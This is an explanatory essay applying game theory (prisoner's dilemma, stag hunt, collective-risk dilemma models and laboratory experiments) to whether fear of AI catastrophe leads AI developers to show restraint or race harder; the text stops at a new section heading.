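# Whether Greater Perceived Catastrophe Risk Makes AI Developers Cooperate or Race Harder

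## The question and the ideas it rests on

Leading AI companies compete to build increasingly capable systems, and many of the people who run them think such systems could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction. How this belief affects their competition is a question in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Fear of a common disaster might lead developers to restrain themselves together, or it might lead each to hurry so that a rival does not build these systems first.

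In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, agreeing that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two co-founders of xAI also signed. Meta's leaders had not signed when the Center announced the statement (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023).

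The companies kept building. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes them as rivals for commercial leadership who share the risk of catastrophe. Some industry leaders had called for a slower pace by September 2026, but the safety accord that six AI and chip companies signed with the White House that month sets no limit on speed. Someone who signed sincerely in 2023 could still have kept building, though a cynic may put the signatures down to public relations. People inside the industry object that a company that slows its research may lose its lead to one that does not, and a person who fears catastrophe could hold that objection as easily as one who doesn't.

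One prediction is that more fear would help developers cooperate. Santos and Pacheco (2011) concluded in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy* that a higher risk of a shared loss makes cooperation easier to reach and maintain in joint efforts such as limiting climate change. Tan (2025) argues instead, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, that the prospect of a disaster that would strike everyone fails to deter a race and may even widen the conditions under which developers deploy too early.

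### What "greater risk" can mean

These predictions contradict each other less than they seem to, because they use "risk" in different senses. Santos and Pacheco treat risk as the probability that a group missing its target loses whatever its members have kept, and they vary that probability. Tan uses "higher catastrophic risk" to mean a larger loss if ruin occurs. "Greater perceived risk" covers at least three beliefs, and each may affect a race differently.

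The disaster probability, p, is the chance that an AI built in a hurry causes a catastrophe, and a developer's estimate of it may rise. Such estimates depend on the period they cover. In Gan's example, a risk of 1 percent a month adds up to about 11 percent over a year, so two people who give very different numbers may still agree about the risk.

The developer may instead come to think a disaster would be more severe. Disaster severity, D, is how bad the catastrophe would be for that developer, on the same scale as the prize for success. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) sets the value of a safe win at 1 and allows the harm from an uncontrolled AI to exceed 1, because otherwise that outcome could never count as worse than living under a rival's supremacy. D depends a good deal on whose losses the developer cares about. The companies in Gan's model lose only their own stake in the future.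 A developer who also cared about the rest of humanity would set D far higher.

Increasing the probability of a disaster lowers the expected payoff from hurrying more than increasing its severity by the same proportion. If a developer with no rivals wins a prize of 1 when things go well, its expected payoff from hurrying is (1 − p) − pD, where p is the probability of disaster and D is the loss it inflicts. With p at 10 percent and D at 5, the payoff is 0.4. Doubling D lowers it to −0.1, while doubling p lowers it to −0.2, because a higher p also reduces the chance of winning the prize.

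The remaining belief is about a particular rival. A developer may think its own work fairly safe and a competitor's reckless. In a survey that asked only about "AI risk", this person would look just as worried as somebody who distrusts every developer equally, but the worry is a reason to arrive first. (Disliking what a rival would do with a *safe* success is another matter again, since no disaster has happened in that case.)

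Of the three, the 2023 statement specifies only the severity, which the word "extinction" roughly fixes. The signatories gave no probability and didn't identify who would cause the extinction, so two of them could agree with the whole statement and still draw opposite conclusions about how fast to develop AI.

### Payoff tables and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists use a payoff table to show how a rival affects a player's decision. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. One player's options label the rows, the other's label the columns, and each cell lists the row player's payoff followed by the column player's.

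Suppose two developers, A and B, can each race or show restraint. Racing means developing at full speed and giving up some safety to do so. Restraint can mean pausing, which is stopping development for a time, or pacing, which is advancing no faster than safety work does. The numbers below come from *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001), with "cooperate" relabeled as restraint and "defect" as racing.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
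|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B chooses restraint, A gets 3 for restraint and 4 for racing. If B races, A gets 1 for restraint and 2 for racing. Racing is therefore A's dominant choice, meaning A does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would each get from mutual restraint.

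Both sides racing is also an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own. It is the only equilibrium in this table. Mutual restraint is not one, because either side could move from 3 to 4 by racing instead.

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two arrested partners, each of whom does better by confessing, no matter what the other does. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this form 100 times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). A race is a prisoner's dilemma if each player prefers racing alone to mutual restraint, mutual restraint to mutual racing, and mutual racing to restraint alone.

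A player in this game doesn't need to know anything about the other side to choose a move. Even if A fully believed B's promise to hold back, A would still race, because A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. Reassurance therefore can't make the players cooperate. Something outside the game has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty or a court-enforced contract.

### The stag hunt

A slightly different ranking of outcomes makes trust very important. In a story from Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Skyrms assigns a value of 3 to a hare, 4 to a share of the stag, and 0 to hunting the stag alone.

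| Stag hunt | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither player has a dominant choice now, because each does best by hunting whatever the other hunts. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, and both players prefer the one in which they hunt stag. For AI developers, hunting stag corresponds to restraint and hunting hare to racing, so each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself and racing if the other races. Some writers call this a trust dilemma or an assurance game.

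If A thinks B will hunt stag with probability q, hunting stag is worth 4q to A on average, while hunting hare is worth 3 for certain. So A should hunt stag only if A trusts B enough to put q above three quarters. If A has no idea what B will do and puts the chances at fifty-fifty, A should hunt hare.

Cooperation is harder in larger groups. Skyrms discusses Hume's remark that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people cannot. If five hunters must all stay at their posts and the payoffs are the same, a hunter has to be about 93 percent sure that each of the other four will stay, assuming they decide independently.

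One stated aim of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 declaration was to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took the gravest risks seriously. In a stag hunt, such knowledge could help, but the hunters also need to know that the others will hold back. A frightened developer who expects everyone else to race will race too, even if it knows that its rivals are also afraid.

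Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms takes the prisoner's dilemma above and supposes that after each round there is a 60 percent chance of another. One possible strategy is to restrain until the other side races, and then race in every later round. A player using this strategy earns 7.5 in total against another player using it, while a permanent racer would earn only 7 against it. Against a permanent racer, the strategy earns 4, while racing from the start would earn 5. Each player therefore does better by matching the other's strategy, which makes the repeated game a stag hunt. This doesn't happen if the chance of another round is below 50 percent. AI companies compete repeatedly, with each release, but if one decisive win ends the race, repetition can do little to encourage restraint at the end.

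### Shared and private risk

The prospect of disaster can also change a payoff table. How it does so depends on whether the risk is private, falling only on the developer who was careless, or shared, falling on every developer no matter who causes it.

In most research races, losing harms only the loser. Tan notes that the standard economic models cap a firm's loss at what it has invested in the project. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) also begin with a private risk in AI races. A developer who skips precautions may suffer a setback and lose its own winnings, and the more often it skips them, the more likely this becomes. They treat possible harm to others as an extension. Shared damage is central to Tan's argument, because an AI that escapes control would ruin winner and loser alike.

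A numerical example shows the difference. It uses the same prisoner's dilemma, but racing now brings a one-in-five chance of a disaster that would lower each developer's payoff by 10, an expected loss of 2. For simplicity, the prize is unchanged, and the shared danger is the same whether one developer races or both do. A's payoffs are then as follows.

| | No disaster | Private risk | Shared risk |
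|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A restrains, B races | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A races, B restrains | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With a private risk, restraint becomes the dominant strategy, because it gives a developer a higher payoff whatever the other does (3 rather than 2, or 1 rather than 0). A large enough private risk therefore makes restraint the better choice even for developers who don't trust each other.

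With a shared risk, A still prefers restraint if B restrains. But if B races, A faces the loss either way and does better by racing, with a payoff of 0 rather than −1. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A worse disaster does not weaken A's reason to race when B races. If the expected loss rises from 2 to 200, racing is still better by exactly 1, because A loses the same 200 either way.

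This depends heavily on the simplifications. If a second racer added to the shared danger, A's restraint would reduce that danger, and a large enough loss could reverse the comparison.

A developer's choice also depends on whose losses it counts. If two developers would each lose D in a disaster, their combined loss is 2D, but a self-interested developer considers only its own D. It ignores losses to everyone outside the race.

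### Choosing and copying

So far, the players have known the payoff table, formed a view of the other side, and chosen the option with the highest payoff. This is rational-choice theory, and much of the work on technology races uses it.

Evolutionary game theory assumes much less reasoning by the players. Biologists developed it for animals, which don't reason about payoffs, and social scientists later applied it to habits and norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives a typical rule. Each player compares payoffs with another player chosen at random. If the other's payoff is higher, the player switches to the other's strategy with a probability that grows with the gap. Strategies with higher payoffs spread because others copy them, without anyone having to work out why they do better.

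In a large population, this rule leads to an equation that researchers call the replicator dynamics. If x is the share of players who cooperate, then

rate of change of x = x(1 − x) × (average payoff of cooperators − average payoff of defectors).

Cooperators become more common when they earn more than defectors and less common when they earn less. In the prisoner's dilemma they always earn less, so they die out. In the stag hunt above, if a fraction x of the population hunts stag, stag hunters earn 4x on average and hare hunters earn 3, so stag hunting spreads only once more than three quarters of the population already does it. This threshold matches the earlier one for confidence in one's partner, but here it is a share of the population and doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs.

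Skyrms found that the copying process, in its basic form, discourages cooperation. A population of hare hunters keeps hunting hare, and if players occasionally make random errors, the population spends nearly all its time hunting hare in the long run. Cooperation does better if players can learn whom to deal with, because stag hunters then find one another and prosper. AI developers cannot choose their rivals in that way.

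The two approaches can give different answers to the same problem. Santos and Pacheco grant that rational players who faced their game once would defect. They get cooperation by modelling a population whose members change their behaviour over time, imitating whoever seems to be doing well. This suits a setting with many groups, some of which have already suffered the loss, because the loss lowers their members' payoffs. It is poorly suited to a catastrophe that can happen only once, because careless developers look successful until it happens, and afterwards there may be nobody left to learn from it.

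The word "perceived" is also awkward. Santos and Pacheco write about the perception of risk, but the risk in their equations is the chance of losing, and it affects the payoffs whether or not anyone notices it. A developer who reads a warning and changes course before any disaster is acting more like the players in the payoff tables, who choose deliberately.

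## The case that high shared risk makes groups cooperate

The best-known argument that fear encourages restraint rests on a game called the collective-risk dilemma. Each player in a group holds some money. If enough of them pay into a common fund, everyone keeps what they have left, including those who paid nothing. If too few pay, there is a known probability that everyone loses everything. Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran the game with people in 2008 to model climate negotiations. Santos and Pacheco later analyzed how a large population behaves when it plays the game repeatedly and players copy whoever is doing well. For AI developers, paying into the fund corresponds to restraint, and keeping the money corresponds to racing.

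### The value of being pivotal

Every player in a group of N starts with an endowment b. A contributor gives up a share c of it, which costs cb, and a free-rider gives up nothing. The group needs M contributors. If it has fewer, all its members lose their endowments with probability r, the loss risk. (The loss risk is a close relative of the disaster probability p, but it applies only once a group has missed its target.)

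Since the whole group shares one fate, a player's contribution matters only if exactly M − 1 of the other N − 1 members contribute. With fewer, the group fails anyway, and with more it succeeds anyway. A player whose own choice decides the outcome is called pivotal. If a share x of the population contributes and groups form at random, then

pivotal probability = C(N − 1, M − 1) × x^(M − 1) × (1 − x)^(N − M),

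where C(N − 1, M − 1) is the number of ways to pick M − 1 players out of N − 1.

A pivotal contributor removes a probability r of losing b, which is worth rb on average. It pays cb whether it turns out to be pivotal or not. So the average advantage of contributing over free-riding is

b × (pivotal probability × r − c).

Contributors become more common when this is positive and less common when it is negative. The formula slightly overstates the cost of contributing, because it counts the full cb even when the group goes on to lose everything, in which case contributors would have lost that money anyway.

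In Santos and Pacheco's main example, a group of six needs three contributors, and contributing costs a tenth of a player's endowment. Suppose the endowment is 100 and players have a 90 percent chance of losing everything if the group misses its target. If exactly two others contribute, a player who pays 10 ends with 90, while a player who doesn't pay ends with 10 on average. In every other case, the contributor is 10 poorer. Contributing is worthwhile if the chance that exactly two others contribute is above 11 percent.

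With these numbers the pivotal probability is 10x²(1 − x)³. It is close to zero when almost no one or almost everyone contributes, and peaks at about 0.35 when 40 percent of the population contributes. At that peak the benefit is about 0.35r, which exceeds the cost of 0.1 only if r is above about 0.29. Below that level contributors always earn less than free-riders and die out, whatever their initial number.

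Above it, the population has a tipping point and a stable mix. The formula gives these values:

| Loss risk | Tipping point (share contributing) | Stable share contributing | Groups reaching the target at the stable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | none | 0 | none |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 86% |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 95% |

When the risk of loss is 0.9 and fewer than 13 percent of a population contribute at the start, the share of contributors falls to zero. If more contribute at the start, the share rises to 72 percent and levels off, because by then most groups have more contributors than they need and individuals again do better by free-riding. A higher risk makes it easier for cooperation to start and raises the level at which it settles. Raising the risk from 0.3 to 0.5 has a larger effect than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9.

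The tipping point never falls to zero, though, because a lone contributor cannot save a group that needs three. It gives up its 10 for nothing, even if disaster is certain.

The size of the endowment does not affect these results, because it multiplies the cost and the loss alike. The model therefore captures how likely a disaster is but very little about how severe it is. If a disaster instead costs each player ten times its endowment, the 0.9 in the formula becomes 9, and the smallest loss risk that can support cooperation drops from 0.29 to about 0.03. Greater severity then has the same effect as greater probability. But a lone contributor still gains nothing, because it cannot prevent the larger loss either.

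*Excessive abundance of common resources deters social responsibility* (Chen and Perc, 2014) describes a variant in which the stakes affect cooperation. Players draw their endowments from a common stock that their contributions help maintain. Cooperation lasted only if the stock survived without becoming too plentiful.

### Two players who must both contribute

The argument is simplest with two players who must both contribute. A player is then pivotal whenever the other contributes, so the probability of being pivotal is x, and contributing is worthwhile only if x exceeds c/r. With a cost of 0.1, x must be above 0.5 when the loss risk is 0.2, but only above 0.11 when the loss risk is 0.9. The payoffs to one player with an endowment of 1 show why the thresholds differ.

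| | Loss risk 0.2 | Loss risk 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both contribute | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only this player contributes | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Only the other contributes | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Neither contributes | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Both columns are stag hunts. A player who keeps its money gets the same payoff whatever the other does, like a hunter who goes after hares. Compared with keeping the money, a player who contributes loses 0.1 in either column if the other doesn't contribute. If both contribute, each gains 0.1 when the loss risk is low and 0.8 when it is high. The higher risk doesn't change the payoff when both contribute, but it makes keeping the money nearly worthless, so a player needs much less confidence in its partner before contributing makes sense.

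If two AI developers were in this position, and each expected a catastrophe with probability 0.9 unless both held back, even an 11 percent chance that the rival would hold back would make restraint worthwhile. This assumes that a developer loses little by holding back and that catastrophe is as likely if one developer races as if both do.

A player that expects to be pivotal should contribute whenever r is greater than c, because it should compare the payoffs from its own two options. Santos and Pacheco instead compared different players' payoffs, and expected rational players to free-ride in a single game because a free-rider always ends up better off than a contributor in the same group. In the six-player game, three contributors and three free-riders form an equilibrium because any contributor who stopped would be exposed to the loss, and no free-rider would gain by contributing. Universal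 free-riding is also an equilibrium. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), a paper about language models playing the same game, aptly describes the effect of risk as turning a "defection trap" into a "coordination problem".

### Why small groups and demanding targets help

Larger groups need a higher risk of loss to sustain cooperation, because one contribution seldom decides the outcome. If each contributor gives up a tenth of their endowment and half the group must contribute, the formula requires a risk of at least 0.23 in groups of four, 0.29 in groups of six, 0.42 in groups of twelve and 0.86 in groups of 48.

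Raising the target has a mixed effect. These are the values for groups of six at a loss risk of 0.9:

| Contributors needed | Tipping point | Stable share contributing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 1 |

A demanding target allows few free-riders, since a group that needs contributions from five of its six members fails if two don't contribute. Cooperation is therefore nearly universal once established, but it is hard to start because a player's contribution counts only if many others contribute too.

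Santos and Pacheco were optimistic that cooperation could get started, because of their results in small populations. They simulated 50 players who sometimes copied the wrong person and who switched strategy at random about one time in a hundred. At high risk, contributors were in the majority most of the time, wherever the population began. This looks like the reverse of Skyrms's result, in which random errors left a population hunting hare nearly all the time, but the tipping points are very different. Skyrms's hunters needed three quarters of the population to change at once, whereas a tipping point of 13 percent in a population of 50 is about seven people, and chance will sooner or later produce seven contributors. Santos and Pacheco found still more cooperation when some players belonged to many groups and others to few, because well-connected contributors did well and their neighbours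 copied them.

Pacheco, Vasconcelos and Santos (2014), in *Climate change governance, cooperation and self-organization*, found that the larger a group is relative to the whole population, the higher the risk has to be before its members cooperate. For climate policy, they recommended many small agreements rather than a single global one. In their model, players could also pay for an institution that fines free-riders. A single institution covering the whole population increased cooperation only slightly, while separate institutions within each group increased it considerably, especially when the risk of loss was low.

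Little of this advice carries over to AI. Each group in the model faces its own risk of disaster, so a group that meets its target is safe whatever happens to the others. A group of careful AI developers would not be protected if an outsider's system caused a worldwide catastrophe. The case for small groups applies to AI only to the extent that few companies can build the most dangerous systems.

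### When the danger responds to what players do

So far the risk of loss has been fixed, so a group one contributor short has faced the same risk as a group with no contributors. In *Averting group failures in collective-risk social dilemmas*, Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2012) made the risk rise with a group's shortfall and used one parameter to set how sharply it rose. Their players were placed on a grid and played in overlapping groups of five.

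When the risk rose only gently as contributions fell, everyone ended up free-riding. For moderate targets, a sharper rise generally produced more cooperation. For a target so high that all five members had to contribute, an intermediate rise worked best. In one example, a group with four contributors faced a loss risk of about 38 percent under the intermediate rise, which ended in full cooperation, and near-certain loss under the sharp one, which ended in full free-riding. When four contributors face the same risk as none, those on the edge of a cooperative cluster earn less than the free-riders next to them, so the cluster cannot grow.

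Danger can also build up or fade as behaviour changes. Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2023), in *Coevolutionary dynamics via adaptive feedback in collective-risk social dilemma game*, let the loss risk rise with free-riding and fall with contributions:

rate of change of r = r(1 − r) × [u(1 − x) − x].

Here u is the rate at which free-riding raises the risk divided by the rate at which contributing lowers it. The risk holds steady when x equals u/(1 + u). The population can stay at this point if the point lies above the pivotal peak, because each new contributor then makes the others less likely to be pivotal, and departures from the point correct themselves. Below the peak, losing one contributor makes contributing less attractive to the rest.

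In the six-player example, the peak is at 40 percent. If u is 2, two thirds of the population can keep contributing while the loss risk stays near 0.61, provided enough people contribute at the start. If u is 0.5, the resting point is one third, which is below the peak, and the population ends with no contributors and the risk at its maximum. At the boundary between these cases, Liu and colleagues found endless cycles in which contributions and risk rise and fall. Cooperation fails at the lower u, even though free-riding raises the risk more slowly there, because the risk falls too easily once people contribute. Free-riding then spreads, and by the time the risk has climbed back, too few contributors are left for one more to make a difference.

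This suggests that successful restraint could undermine itself by making everybody feel safe. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* (Pacheco and Santos, 2024) reports a more hopeful result from a model of 40 rich and 160 poor countries, in which the risk depended on the share of groups that missed their targets. The population settled where about 83 percent of rich countries and 78 percent of poor ones contributed, although the risk was below 10 percent. A fixed risk would have had to exceed 25 percent to produce the same success. Cooperation apparently survives at such a low risk because a run of failures would push the risk back up. It was weaker when the risk fell more steeply with success.

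Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games*, let the cost of contributing change as well as the risk. In their model, contributions lower both the risk and the cost, while a higher risk raises the cost. They found that the outcome in which nobody contributes and both risk and cost are at their maximum is stable whatever the settings. The reason is again that a lone contributor has zero probability of being pivotal, so no level of loss risk makes contributing worthwhile.

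Wang and colleagues also found cooperative outcomes, and the population's starting point determined which outcome it reached. In some of their examples, more starting points led to cooperation than to collapse. Raising the target increased the share of contributors in the cooperative outcome and slightly increased the success rate, but fewer starting points led to that outcome. Wang and colleagues suggest that a temporary subsidy could be enough to move a population past the tipping point, after which cooperation would sustain itself. On this account, a brief, well-supported pause could do lasting good, though the model does not guarantee that the first few participants will join.

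Better safety methods do not necessarily solve that problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection*, separated ordinary contributions from a protective activity that costs extra and works only when enough players take part. A surveillance network for epidemics is one of their examples. The advantage of adding protection to an ordinary contribution is

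(loss × effectiveness × probability of completing the quorum in a group that would otherwise face the loss) − extra cost.

A single protector in a population of free-riders cannot meet a quorum of two or more. Making protection more effective therefore doesn't help it get started, though very effective protection can persist once enough players provide it. Universal free-riding can still end in Li and colleagues' model, because each free-rider adds to the danger. Even a lone ordinary contributor lowers it slightly, and if the loss is large enough, that small reduction can make contributing worthwhile.

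In most of these models, players don't check the risk. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026) came closer to studying *perceived* risk in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty*. They drew the risk of loss at random from 0 to 1 and added players who pay a fee to learn it, then contribute only if it is at or above a tolerance threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, these players would contribute in about 80 percent of games, and with a threshold of 0.8, in about 20 percent.

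Players who contributed only when the risk exceeded a threshold raised contributions and helped more groups reach their targets, provided the threshold was low. As the threshold rose, the benefit shrank, and eventually groups did worse than they would have with only unconditional contributors and free-riders. Copying favoured players with moderate thresholds, even though these did not produce the most cooperation. Learning the true risk helps a group if its members are easily alarmed, but people who are hard to alarm may use the same information as a reason to do nothing.

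### What the result depends on

Santos and Pacheco called their model a "bare metaphor" and noted that it allows only two choices, while real negotiators have better information and can decide how much to give. Those simplifications seem fairly harmless, but others matter more for a technology race.

A free-rider in this game gains only the contribution it saves, which in the main example is a tenth of its endowment. If contributing cost more than about 35 percent of the endowment, even a 100 percent risk of loss could not sustain contributions in that population, because the pivotal probability never gets that high. A developer that pauses might give up much more than a tenth of its value. It might also hand the lead to a rival, a risk that contributors in the collective-risk dilemma don't face.

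The players also know how many contributors they need. Pacheco and colleagues replaced the fixed target with one drawn at random from a range, and found that enough uncertainty could turn the coordination problem back into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose six players know only that the target is equally likely to be any number from one to six. However many others contribute, a player has a one in six chance of making the difference between missing the target and meeting it. If contributing costs a tenth of a player's money, it is worthwhile only if the loss risk is above 0.6. At a loss risk of 0.5, the players could sustain cooperation if they knew the target was three, but not with this unknown target. Everybody would prefer universal contribution, which leaves each player with 90 out of 100, to universal free-riding, which leaves 50 on average, yet each player does better by not contributing.

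When the risk is above 0.6, the same uncertainty helps cooperation. There is no longer a tipping point, because even a lone contributor might be the one who was needed. Nobody knows how many AI developers would have to hold back to prevent a catastrophe. According to this calculation, that uncertainty discourages restraint when people think the danger is moderate and encourages it when they think the danger is extreme.

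Everyone in the group also faces the same loss with the same probability, no matter who failed to contribute. The game therefore doesn't model a developer that trusts its own work and fears only a rival's.

Finally, cooperation spreads here through copying over many rounds, which requires other groups to learn from. In *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2009) examined a related game in which the group can be as large as the entire population. When it is that large, contributors always do worse than free-riders, with or without a target. Everyone meets the same fate, so free-riders are always richer by the amount they didn't contribute, and players who copy the most successful will copy free-riders.

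A few leading AI developers facing one worldwide catastrophe are a group of this kind, so they cannot reach restraint through imitation, however high the risk. They can still reach it through reasoning, because the formula also works for a player who thinks ahead and treats x as its estimate of the chance that each rival will hold back. With six developers, a target of three, a cost of a tenth and a loss risk of 0.9, restraint would be the better choice for a developer that put this chance between 13 and 72 percent. A developer with a lower estimate would race because it expected the group to miss the target anyway, and one with a higher estimate would race because it expected the others to meet the target without it.

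## What people do when a group faces a shared loss

Milinski and colleagues' original experiment, *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), put players in groups of six and gave them €40 each. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept their remaining money and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If it fell short, everyone lost their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the version of the game.

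A player who gives €2 in every round gives up half of the €40. The table compares this with giving nothing, for the case where the group cannot reach €120 without this player's share.

| Loss risk | Average payoff if everyone gives €20 | Average payoff if nobody gives | How sure a player must be that the others will give their €100 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 11% | 5 of 10 |
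| 50% | €20 | €20 | 100% | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | giving never pays | 0 of 10 |

More groups cooperated when the risk was higher, as the evolutionary model predicts. But groups facing a 10 percent risk did better on average by risking the loss than by reaching the target, so their failure to reach it doesn't show that people have to be frightened before they act sensibly.

The results of the 90 percent groups are harder to explain. Half of them failed, even though a player needed only a little confidence in the others and success would have left everyone with €20. "All groups should have made it," Milinski told the news agency IPS, which reported that some players stopped paying in the hope that others would make up the difference. The five groups that failed fell just short, which is the worst way to fail because the players had already given up nearly half of their money and then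 probably lost the rest.

*Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020) repeated the 90 percent version without the climate story. Eight of the 12 groups succeeded, and the other four again came very close. Across both experiments, 13 of 22 groups averted a loss that was 90 percent likely if they failed. The near misses suggest that most players took the danger seriously and that the failed groups could not settle who would pay the last few euros.

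### Not knowing where the danger begins

Those players knew that €120 would make them safe. AI developers have no such figure. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) studied what happens as the figure becomes less certain. Their 2012 experiment had found that uncertainty about how much the group had to contribute destroyed cooperation, while uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference.

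In the 2014 experiment, 500 students in groups of ten each decided once how many chips to buy for their group. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member. If the group bought too few, every member lost €15. Some groups knew the threshold was 150 chips. For others, a computer drew the threshold from a range centred on 150 after they had chosen.

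Suppose the threshold is somewhere from 140 to 160 chips and the group is about to buy 160, enough to be safe. A player who buys one fewer expensive chip saves €1 and forgoes the €0.05 return, a gain of €0.95. This also creates a 1 in 20 chance of missing the threshold and losing €15, which costs the player €0.75 on average. The player does better by not buying the chip, and so does everyone else, which puts them in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation breaks down, although each member would end up €16 richer if everyone bought 16 chips than if nobody bought any.

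If the range is 145 to 155, leaving out the chip creates a 1 in 10 chance of the loss, which costs the player €1.50 on average. That is more than the €0.95 saving, so the player does better by buying the chip, provided the others do their part, and the game is a stag hunt again. This holds as long as the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips, which is the €15 loss divided by the €0.95 saving.

The same arithmetic explains why uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, a player who goes by averages still counts it as €15, so none of the comparisons change.

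| Range of possible thresholds | Average loss prevented by the last chip | Groups that made themselves safe | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (known) | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145 to 155 version, the six groups that didn't make themselves fully safe still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping the loss. In the three versions with wider ranges, only one of the 30 groups had any chance of escaping, about 7 percent. Ten groups per version is a small sample, but the collapse came where the calculation predicted, between two ranges that most people would struggle to tell apart.

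The last column bears on whether talking to each other would be enough to make developers cooperate. All these players made non-binding pledges beforehand about how much they would give. They mostly kept their pledges when it was in their interest, but in the prisoner's dilemmas, many used them to persuade others to contribute.

Players who make only one decision cannot see whether others are keeping their promises. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, instead used the ten-round game. Players were in groups of six, started with $40 each, and made pledges before the first and sixth rounds. A group that missed the target was certain to lose 90 percent of its remaining money. In Milinski's game, such a group would probably, but not certainly, lose everything. The average loss is the same in both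 games.

Nine of ten groups reached a known target of $120. When the target could be anywhere from $0 to $240, groups contributed $101 on average, about nine times the $11 that Hurlstone and colleagues calculated self-interested players would contribute. This gave the groups a 42 percent chance of escaping the loss, far better than the near-zero success of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups under their widest range.

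Repetition probably helped, but another difference between the two games also favors the repeated one. Its range starts at zero, so every dollar contributed adds a little safety, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's groups had to contribute 100 chips before they gained any.

Hurlstone and colleagues also tested whether a warning halfway through could help groups that had started out uncertain about the threshold. Some groups learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. The wider range did not help, and those groups had a 38 percent chance of avoiding the loss. Groups given the narrower range had a 61 percent chance, up from 42 percent, but with so few groups the improvement could be luck.

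Even among the ten groups that received the precise warning, only two paid the $132, or $22 per member, that would have made them completely safe. Most settled for an amount near the middle of the range. If AI developers behaved the same way, a worrying test result would prompt joint restraint only if it showed fairly exactly where the danger began, and the restraint would probably fall short of what safety required.

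All these players knew the odds of each possible threshold, but nobody can give AI developers such odds. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some studies found that groups do worse when they don't know the odds, while others found no significant effect.

### Not knowing when time runs out

A developer may also be unsure how long it has. Fernández Domingos and colleagues tested the effect of this kind of uncertainty by varying when their game ended. The control groups knew they had ten rounds. In a second version, the game had a one in three chance of ending after each round from the eighth onwards, and in a third it had a one in five chance from the sixth onwards. Players in every version knew that the average was ten rounds, and they faced the same target of 120 units and 90 percent risk of loss.

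Players who didn't know the deadline gave more in the early rounds, but their groups did not succeed more often. Fernández Domingos and colleagues report that 8 of 12 groups succeeded with a known deadline, 9 of 14 with a slightly uncertain one and 7 of 15 with a very uncertain one. These differences could easily be due to chance, but samples this small could also easily miss a real decline.

Uncertainty also made the burden less equal. In the successful groups, 21 of 48 players gave exactly their fair share when the deadline was known, compared with 8 of 42 when it was most uncertain. Successful groups in the uncertain versions relied on reciprocity, with players giving more after the others had been generous in a round and less when they had not.

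This result is mildly encouraging for technology developers. Fear that the deadline might come early made people contribute sooner, rather than give up or grab what they could. But the reciprocity depended on seeing what everyone had given in each round, and AI companies can see much less of one another's work.

### Unequal players and the value of talk

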